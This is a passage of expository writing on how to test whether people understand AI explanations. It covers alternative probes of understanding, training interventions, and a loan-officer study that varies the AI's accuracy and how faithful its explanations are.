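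The researcher can find out whether writing was the problem by testing the same knowledge in another way. The nine people who predicted well but named the wrong rule could choose the AI's pattern from a set of drawings. If most of them picked the peak and valley, they knew more than their written answers showed. They could also predict new lines for which their stated rule and the real one lead to different classes. If someone wrote that the AI follows the overall trend, their prediction for a line that rises overall but has a valley in the highlighted part would show whether they actually use that rule. Baer and colleagues also propose interviewing people or having them think aloud to find out how they reached their predictions.

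Another check is to teach people something and see which scores change. Telling people that the AI looks for a peak or a valley should improve their predictions from faithful heatmaps. If it doesn't, the test is probably measuring something else, such as whether people can read a heatmap. A warning about unusual cases should help people catch mistakes without making them better at predicting the AI. If the first kind of training improves only predictions and the second improves only the detection of mistakes, the two are probably separate abilities.

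Different results support each reading. If explaining is harder than predicting, it makes sense that almost everyone who could state the peak-and-valley rule could use it, while many who used it couldn't state it. In the food experiment, the problem looks more like a poor prediction test, because people could have scored higher by ignoring the explanations. Ratings have been a poor substitute for either predictions or decisions.

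These studies compare averages between groups, so we mostly don't know whether people who score higher on the tests also make better decisions. To find out, the lender would have to test the same loan officers twice. They would first predict the program's decisions on some applications, then review others a few weeks later with the program's advice in view. The second set should include mistakes by the program, and the lender should count separately how often officers accept its good decisions and how often they overrule its bad ones.

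Baer and colleagues also recommend varying the AI's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness separately. For the lender, some of the program's wrong decisions would come with a faithful explanation of the faulty reasoning, and others with an explanation that makes the decision look sensible. If officers with high prediction scores catch more mistakes than other officers when the explanation is faithful, the prediction test measures something useful for the job. If they don't, the lender needs a different test to choose its explanations.
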